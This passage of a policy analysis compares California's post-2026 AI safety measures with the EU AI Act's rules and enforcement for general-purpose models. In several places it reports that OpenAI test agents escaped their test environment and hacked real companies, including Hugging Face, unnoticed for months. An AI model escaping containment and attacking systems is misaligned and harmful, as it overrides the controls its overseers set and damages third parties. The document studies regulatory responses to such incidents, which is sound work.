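The narrow definition was partly deliberate. Newsom's first expert group had advised in 2025 that developers should initially have to report only a narrow set of harms. Two members of the team that wrote that advice, Scott Singer and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also worked on *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., November 2026). *Trust but Verify* argues that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It still defends SB 53 as a first step, but argues that risks that were hypothetical when the law passed have become "serious, documented concerns".

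### Whether SB 1047 would have worked better

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom was wrong to choose the narrower one. Wiener's argument is good on reporting but weaker on prevention.

SB 1047 would probably have covered the model behind the agents, since a leading OpenAI model of 2026 is likely to exceed both its compute and cost thresholds. OpenAI would then have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, even if nobody had been hurt. Safety incidents could include a model acting on its own or the failure of critical controls.

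But the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have argued that breaking into one website did not. The attorney general could have answered that a model able to escape a test and hack a real company is closer to being able to attack a power grid. The second argument seems stronger, though a court might have disagreed.

The ban on dangerous models, SB 1047's strictest provision, would probably not have helped. It did not apply to training or to "reasonable evaluation", and OpenAI was testing these agents when they escaped. The attorney general would have had to argue that a test with such weak barriers was not reasonable. The duty to assess a model before using or releasing it had the same exception.

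The duties on security, shutdown and a written safety protocol would have applied before training began. The shutdown requirement is the measure Newsom later revived most prominently, but it would have done nothing about agents whose hacking went unnoticed for months, because someone must first know that there is something to shut down.

The yearly audits that SB 1047 would have required from 2026 might have been more useful, because an auditor could have checked whether the company was following its own rules for isolating tests. That would have helped only if the company's protocol contained such rules and the audit came before the escape.

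SB 1047 would also have allowed larger fines. If the model's training compute had cost $200 million, OpenAI could have faced a $20 million fine for a first violation, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53. But for most violations of SB 1047, the attorney general would have had to prove harm or an imminent threat.

So SB 1047 would probably have led to a prompt report to the attorney general, but it might not have stopped the hack. A report would still have been valuable. ARI and other advocacy groups complained in their September letter to the Senate that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. The public learned of many incidents because companies chose to disclose them, and nobody outside the companies knows how many others there were.

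### The developers' call for a slowdown

In early September a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could "kill all humans", and former colleagues quickly agreed, according to Kuang. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for a slowdown in AI development, and several other industry leaders endorsed the idea. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) describes new commitments from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. President Trump called the appeals for a slowdown a "conspiracy".

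Amodei also asked for outside monitoring of developers, and both Anthropic and OpenAI said they would commit to it. This was a large change from 2024, when OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and Anthropic argued for weaker powers. But a company can abandon a voluntary commitment, and the advocacy groups wrote that such promises "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

The companies' support also had limits. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, called for common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents, with the United States taking the lead. It also listed building an automated AI researcher among the company's main aims, with people remaining part of the process. Two months later, California proposed a power to cap that kind of work.

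### Newsom's September order

Newsom first responded with a program, announced on 10 August, to help state agencies, local governments and operators of critical infrastructure detect and resist cyberattacks (Governor of California, 2026). The program included no requirements or requests for AI developers.

In September Newsom signed two laws on outside checks on AI. SB 813 creates a system for certifying organizations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for them. As Kuang points out, neither law requires developers to use these services.

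Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26 on 18 September. He gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise him on whether four changes to state law would be feasible and effective:

- large developers would have independent evaluators working inside their laboratories;
- outside organizations would verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers must already produce;
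- frontier models would need a "kill switch", which an outside organization would test on an ongoing basis;
- developers would have to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those of that summer.

SB 1047 had contained versions of the shutdown requirement, the outside checks and the wider reporting. Permanent evaluators inside a laboratory would go further than the bill's yearly audit. But Newsom's order only asked for advice, and CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) notes that it did not require a shutoff.

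He also told the agency to have its procedures for certifying safety assessors ready by 1 May 2027 and to finish setting up the auditor register by 1 December 2027. These dates matter because a law requiring developers to hire certified assessors could not work until some had been certified.

Newsom also described the economics differently. In the order he cited California's 32 leading AI companies, as he had when vetoing SB 1047, but he now wrote that innovation and growth were "fully compatible with common sense regulations". The companies were as important to California as before, so their importance alone cannot explain both decisions.

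### The November report

On 23 September, Newsom's office named the people who would advise on the recommendations (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). They were Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI regulation at Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor and former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute.

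The 2024 group included Fei-Fei Li, who opposed SB 1047. Two members of the new group were much less sympathetic to the industry in their public comments. Reich said a frontier developer's cafeteria faced more oversight than its models, and Nelson accused large technology companies of "a cavalier attitude toward risk". A governor who chooses such advisers has a fair idea of what they will recommend, so Newsom's choice is some evidence that he wanted stricter rules.

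The agency's 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. Its main recommendations, as California's governor summarized them, go beyond SB 1047 in several ways.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Recommendations of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets safety standards | Mostly the developer, in its own protocol | The state, through baseline standards |
| Who must follow them | Developers of models above the compute and cost thresholds | All AI companies |
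| Outside checks | Yearly audit | Independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to do it, and decides when | Developer must have a verified way to do it, and the state can order it in an emergency |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, if the risk of critical harm has increased | A wider range of incidents than under SB 53 |
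| Automated AI research | No specific limit | Power to impose a cap |

The emergency power is clearly a blocking power, because the state could use it without first going to court. A company would presumably have to challenge the order afterwards.

Standards for all AI companies would also answer Newsom's main objection to SB 1047, that it ignored smaller models. This is some evidence that he was sincere in 2024, since SB 53 had not addressed that problem. But covering every company could make the rules very broad. A two-person startup and a frontier developer do not need the same precautions against biological weapons, so legislators would have to decide how much the baseline should require of each.

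The most unusual recommendation concerns recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds its own successors. The agency wanted California to have the authority to cap automated AI research once that research created a material risk of catastrophe. But it also advised, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately," as quoted in AI Special Session's *Newsom*, the website of a campaign that wants an immediate cap. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI praised the report for including a ban on recursive self-improvement, but that overstates the recommendation, which would let the state impose a cap only if the risk arose.

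The campaigners argue that AI moves faster than government, so a cap imposed only once the danger is clear may come too late. Their argument is stronger for AI than for most technologies, because automated research could speed up the development that officials are trying to watch. This research also takes place inside companies, where outsiders see little of it. But nobody has shown at what point automated research becomes dangerous. An immediate cap might stop harmless work, or even work on making models safer, and a badly chosen limit could discredit the idea of a cap.

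An official who already holds a reserve power can act in days instead of waiting for a new law. But the official must be willing to use it and must know what is happening inside the companies. The recommendation to require more openness about automated research is therefore essential to the cap.

### The special session

Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so he had little time to turn the report into law. California's constitution lets a governor call the legislature into special session on subjects he chooses, though he cannot make it pass anything. Bills passed in a special session take effect 91 days after it closes, while most bills passed in the regular 2027 session will not take effect until January 2028.

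By early December Newsom had not called a special session. He had raised the possibility with Politico in September, before he signed his order. On 23 November he told the Sacramento Press Club, "I would love to do it. But I need a partner," according to The San Francisco Focal's *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026). The legislature's leaders had not publicly committed to one.

On 1 December Newsom said his successor, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, was more likely to call the session. In the meantime, Newsom planned another executive order to let agencies start preparing for laws that had not yet passed. Four legislators had drafted bills based on the report, according to KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Newsom to Fast-Track AI Safety Rules as California Transition Looms* (2026) adds that industry groups were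 already worried about compliance costs and the speed of the changes.

The governor was now asking for strict laws and could not find a partner in the legislature, the reverse of 2024. This weakens the theory that legislatures want restraint and governors block it, but only slightly, because the new legislature was not due to meet until 7 December, about four weeks before Newsom was to leave office. Its leaders also had good reason to negotiate with his successor, who would have to carry out the laws.

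A more cynical explanation is that by saying he would act if others joined him, Newsom could take credit for a strict proposal without having to fight for it. He did not legally need the leaders' permission to call a session. But a session that ended without a law would have embarrassed him and might have hurt the bills' chances, and he said he wanted "a result".

Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly in January. In Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), a digest of the governor's press releases, he says companies "do not get to grade their own safety" and calls for "verification, not pinky promises". He described the report as a starting point, which leaves him free to drop the emergency power or the cap. His campaign's *Artificial Intelligence* promised "firm guardrails" against several harms, including from AI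 operating beyond human oversight, through a process that would hear from industry without being "captured by it". These statements fit a bill requiring independent testing better than they fit any particular limit on research.

### Hochul's similar suggestion

Governor Hochul of New York followed Newsom within days. On 21 September she said the state was exploring an AI "kill switch", which would let companies or the government turn off a model in an emergency. In *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*, Edwards (2026) calls this a significant about-face, because Hochul had removed the ban on unsafe releases from the RAISE Act less than a year earlier.

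Hochul offered less than Newsom did, and she announced no deadline for a proposal on the kill switch. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that she did introduce Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer, as the first full-time employee of the office that will oversee the RAISE Act. The office can recommend changes to the act, so its recommendations could lead to a stricter bill.

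Hochul called President Trump's approach to AI an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions". A White House official replied that "the most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy". Hochul and Newsom are both Democrats, and a dispute with Trump over AI probably helps them with their voters. That gives them a reason to propose strict rules even if they don't expect to enact them.

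In July, before the September alarm about rogue agents, Hochul ordered a one-year moratorium on building large data centers in New York. The order shows that a governor will sometimes put a binding limit on the AI industry, though it is not restraint in the strict sense because it limits construction rather than models.

### What the change implies about the veto

Newsom's return to the vetoed measures is better evidence about the veto than anything he wrote in 2024. He rejected a shutdown requirement that year and later asked for one, though he still had the same state economy to protect and was still expected to run for president. This suggests that his refusal in 2024 depended on circumstances and that he was not opposed to restraining AI under all conditions.

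By then, models had broken into real companies and the public was alarmed, but industry leaders had also begun asking for a slowdown and accepting outside monitors. Newsom may well have backed outside evaluation only because the companies had agreed to it. That explanation is less convincing for the power to cap automated research, given OpenAI's plans, or for the emergency shutdown power, which the companies' voluntary commitments did not require.

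It also matters that Newsom was about to leave office, because he will not have to order a shutdown himself or deal with a company that threatens to move to Texas. His expected presidential campaign weakens this objection, since a candidate still needs donors and voters. Hochul's example weakens it too, because she was running for re-election when she made her suggestion, although it was much vaguer than Newsom's.

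The 2026 response fits fairly well with the conditions that *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* gives for an effective warning. People noticed the incidents and blamed AI for them, which was easy because the agents had acted without a human attacker. Some people who had been building the technology called for a slowdown. A detailed policy was also ready, partly because Wiener and his allies had spent 2024 writing one. A vetoed bill can therefore influence later law, because a governor who needs to act quickly can start from it.

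Still, Newsom acted only after models had done some damage. SB 1047's safety duties would have begun to apply in 2025, while any law based on the November report will arrive in 2027 at the earliest. Newsom had agreed in his veto letter that California could not wait for a major catastrophe. He did act before one, since the hacks were far less serious, but that was partly luck. If the first serious incident had been an engineered pandemic, a government that waited for an incident would have acted too late.

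Recommendations are also easy to make, and Bayes' theorem can again show how much they should count as evidence. In the earlier example, the veto raised the estimated probability that governments will not act from 50% to 57%. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that after such a summer a government that would never restrain AI had a 50% chance of publishing recommendations like these, and a government willing to restrain it had a 90% chance. The estimate then falls from 57% to about 42%.

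The legislature's decision in 2027 would be stronger evidence. Suppose a law with an emergency shutdown power has a 10% chance of passing if the pessimist is right and a 60% chance otherwise. Its passage would lower the estimated probability that the pessimist is right from 42% to about 11%, and its failure would raise it to about 62%, higher than after the veto.

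## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union has had the power to make developers take AI models off its market. No US state has such a power, and in December Congress was still drafting legislation to create one. The EU's power comes from the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, eight weeks before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The Act is a counterexample to the claim that governments will not restrain AI, although officials have not yet used it to stop a model.

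Most of the Act regulates uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, but one chapter covers general-purpose models regardless of their use. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces that chapter through its AI Office.

### Duties on developers

The rules apply to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. The European Commission's *Article 53* lists the basic duties, which are to keep technical documentation for officials, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses "systemic risk".

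The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. At Clark's March 2024 prices, that much computing costs about $7 million, or $10 million with his allowance for failed runs. SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train.

A developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model lacks dangerous capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, according to the legal text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*. The EU had therefore already adopted a fairly simple answer to Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored small models.

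Under the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, developers of models with systemic risk have four further duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay";
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against cyberattack.

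These duties are vague, so the Act provides for a code of practice to fill in the details. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. A developer can either follow the code to demonstrate compliance or convince the Commission that it complies in some other way.

The code's safety chapter requires a company to decide in advance how much systemic risk is acceptable, and to develop, release or use a model only if the risk stays within that limit. The company must always consider weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, within five days, whereas the US state laws require a report of such a theft only once someone is hurt.

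The code therefore contains a rule like SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases, except that the company chooses the limit. By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral had signed the whole code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Google and OpenAI had both opposed SB 1047 a year earlier. They may have found the code easier to accept, but they also had less to gain from resisting because the Act was already law.

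### Fines and the power to recall a model

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the European Commission's *Article 101*. A company with $10 billion in turnover could owe $300 million, 300 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53. A company with large investments but no sales could still be fined up to €15 million. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

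Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to test it. The Commission can do this if a company's documents are not enough to establish compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk.

The European Commission's strongest power comes from Article 93 of the AI Act, which lets it request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that ignores the request can be fined. The Commission does not need a court order first, whereas SB 1047 would have required one.

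Under Article 93, the Commission can request a model's withdrawal if it finds this "necessary and appropriate". It needs more than that to request measures that reduce a risk, because it must first have evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern". A court would probably still expect strong evidence for a step as drastic as withdrawal.

The power has practical limits too. A company that expected to earn $1 billion from a model in Europe might pay a $300 million fine rather than comply, though the Commission could presumably fine it again if it persisted. Nobody can recall copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. A company that withdrew its model from Europe could also keep selling it elsewhere.

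If a developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can also make the offer legally binding and close the investigation without a withdrawal or a fine. Most regulators prefer a settlement to a long court fight, so this may be more common than a recall.

### The attempt to replace the rules with self-regulation

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no rules specifically for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for developers of such models. The Parliament then had to agree on a text with the Council, which represents the governments of the 27 member countries.

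In November 2023, with talks on the AI Act nearly finished, France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead of binding rules. Developers would have published descriptions of their models' abilities and limits, and would have faced no sanctions at first. The dispute threatened the whole Act because the Parliament's negotiators refused to drop binding rules for the most powerful models.

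Two of the three governments, France and Germany, had a national company to protect. France had Mistral, then a few months old, which lobbied against the rules with help from Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had a stake in it. Germany had Aleph Alpha, which had just announced a funding round of about $500 million. Both companies wanted the law to regulate applications instead of models, a position Andrew Ng later took in California. They also argued that strict rules would leave Europe dependent on American technology. In February 2024, weeks after the governments had accepted the final text, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed some members of the Parliament.

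The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. They kept binding duties and fines but reserved the heavier duties for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a level that Mistral's models had not reached. Developers could follow codes of practice to comply with the law, but the codes would not replace it. The governments' ambassadors approved the text unanimously in February 2024, and the Parliament passed it in March by 523 votes to 46.

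France, Germany and Italy helped shape a law that gives companies a large part in deciding what counts as safe, though they did not get the self-regulation they wanted. The European dispute ended in a compromise, whereas Newsom's veto stopped every provision of SB 1047, including those he said he liked.

### What the digital omnibus delayed

Companies kept pressing for changes after the Act passed. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European businesses, including Mistral, Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. The Commission refused at first, but in November it proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several laws that would delay some of the AI rules.

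Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement will apply from December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Rules for AI built into products such as toys and medical devices will apply from August 2028, a year later than planned. The package also weakened a duty to train staff and banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

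The official reason for the delay, given in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The missing standards were a real problem, but the delay also suited companies that wanted more time. The Parliament approved the package in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

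The omnibus did not change the rules for frontier models. The amended Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, keeps the 10^25 threshold and the four duties on models with systemic risk. Cooley confirms that the enforcement date for these duties also stayed the same.

The delayed rules mostly govern how people use AI, the approach Newsom had recommended in his veto letter. Such rules affect thousands of European employers, banks and manufacturers, who all have reason to complain. The rules for the most powerful models apply to a few companies, most of them American. The omnibus therefore shows that governments will postpone AI rules that burden their own businesses, even after passing them by a large majority.

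The package slightly strengthened the AI Office. The regulation makes the Office solely responsible for supervising most products that a company builds on its own model, such as a developer's chatbot, and lets it withdraw them from the market. The Office can withdraw products only to enforce the Act's rules for AI products, and many of those rules are now delayed.

### Enforcement since August 2026

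Before August 2026, the Commission depended on companies' cooperation. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament about the model's cyber risks, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI, by contrast, gave the Commission access to its own new model.

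The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face happened shortly before the new powers began. Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. By 31 July the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' hacking, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo).

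The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after enforcement began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was time for the companies "to get their house in order" and that officials could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. According to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with actual incidents.

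*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, October 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and made formal requests. The Office wanted to know, among other things, whether the companies ran their models in environments that the models could not escape.

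The investigation may fail because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for "research, development or prototyping" before putting them on the market. According to Constantin, some lawyers say this exemption covers testing. If they are right, the EU's law has much the same gap as SB 1047, which exempted reasonable evaluation.

The Commission has some good replies. Article 55 expressly covers systemic risks from a model's "development", a word that would add little if the Act ignored everything before release. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that developers must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. And the exemption should not protect a company that tests a model it already sells in Europe. The lawyers could answer that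 the duty to assess development risks begins only once a model is on the market. A court will have to decide which reading is right.

By early December the Commission did not appear to have fined a developer or asked one to withdraw a model under these rules. This is not surprising after four months, since the Commission had described dialogue with companies as its "first tool of choice" and the detailed rules for evaluations and fines took effect only on 10 August.

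A staff shortage may slow the work further. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission is seeking more capacity to test models but expects to have it only by 2027, technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*.

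### The EU and the US states on the scale of restraint

| Level | EU rules for models with systemic risk | Laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Mostly to officials and business customers | Published safety frameworks and release reports |
| Incident reporting | Without undue delay | 72 hours or 15 days |
| Outside audit | No yearly audit, but officials can test a model | Yearly in Illinois from 2028 |
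| Liability | None in the AI Act | None added |
| Shutdown requirement | None | None |
| Blocking power | Withdrawal or recall at the Commission's request, backed by fines | None |
| Cap on development | None | None |

The EU's law is stricter than the US state laws mainly because it lets officials block models and impose larger fines. The public may learn less from it, since companies send most of their documents to officials. In 2025, the EU dropped a plan for a separate law on AI liability. From 9 December 2026, a new directive on defective products, including software, will make it easier to sue over some kinds of harm.

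The EU's power over a model comes from control of its own market. This power counts as government restraint in the strict sense because it can limit a release, but it would not stop a company from training a dangerous model in San Francisco and using it there. California could regulate the laboratory itself, so an equally strict California law would restrain developers more than an EU one.

### Why the EU went further

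**No single official could veto the Act.** Newsom could veto SB 1047 on his own, but blocking a law in the Council takes at least four countries that together have more than 35% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy had about 47% but needed a fourth country. This explanation fits the events well, though it leaves out how hard it is in practice to outvote the EU's three largest countries. The rules for models were also part of a much larger law that most governments wanted, so blocking them meant risking the rest, whereas SB 1047 was a standalone bill.

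The institutional advantage applies only to lawmaking. The Commission alone decides whether to request a withdrawal, just as California's governor alone decided whether to veto SB 1047.

**Europe had fewer leading developers to lose.** The strongest evidence for this explanation is that France and Germany, which had promising developers, tried to weaken the EU's rules. Italy fits poorly, because it also tried to weaken them but had no comparable company. Illinois has no leading frontier developer either and passed only an audit law, so lacking a local industry is not enough by itself to make a government adopt a blocking power.

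This explanation supports the pessimist's case most, because if governments restrain only other countries' companies, the EU's law is little evidence of what the United States or China would do. Importing AI also puts pressure on governments not to restrain it, since a recall would take a model away from European businesses while their American competitors kept it. Virkkunen said in July that advanced models must be safe but also that Europeans "must have access to use them".

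**The EU has a long tradition of product-safety law.** "Withdraw" and "recall" are ordinary terms in laws on toys or lifts, and European officials already had procedures for both, which probably made it easier to propose the same power over AI models. But the tradition explains the form of that power better than it explains why the EU adopted it. US regulators can order recalls of cars and some medical products, yet Congress has not extended that approach to AI models. The EU's high-risk rules were also delayed, even though they resemble ordinary product law most closely.

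**The EU legislated at a favorable time.** ChatGPT had made AI a public concern before the negotiations ended, and the Parliament wanted to finish before its elections in June 2024. After those elections, European leaders talked much more about competitiveness, and the omnibus followed. The same rules might well have failed if the Commission had proposed them in 2025. But California's legislature passed SB 1047 only nine months after the European deal, so the political mood cannot explain the whole difference in outcomes. Europe's governments also knew that enforcement would not begin for more than two years, which made a strict law easier to accept.

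### How much the comparison can bear

All four explanations predict that the EU would go further than California did in 2024, so this comparison alone cannot show which is right. The most plausible account combines the first two. Opponents of the Act had no single point at which they could block it, and most governments had little to lose. In the 2023 dispute, the countries with AI developers objected but could not win alone, which supports both explanations.

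The AI Act disproves the broad claim that no government will give itself the power to stop a frontier model. The pessimist's narrower claim, that governments would not use such a power against a profitable model, is still open. The Commission had an early chance to use its power after the hacks of 2026, and it responded by asking questions. That response doesn't show that the Commission was timid, because a cautious regulator building a case would also have asked questions, especially after incidents that had not killed anyone.

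In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for about four weeks. The authority acted over privacy and the protection of children, so the case shows that European officials will interrupt a popular AI service over harms far short of a catastrophe. But the authority was an independent regulator enforcing an established law, and elected officials were less willing to restrict AI. Deputy prime minister Matteo Salvini called the decision disproportionate, and eight months after the order the Italian government was arguing for self-regulation.

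The Commission is more exposed to political pressure than a national privacy regulator because it also negotiates trade with the United States. Stan notes that Washington has threatened tariffs over EU fines on American technology companies. A request to withdraw a leading American model could lead to a trade dispute as well as a lawsuit, and European exporters would bear much of the cost.
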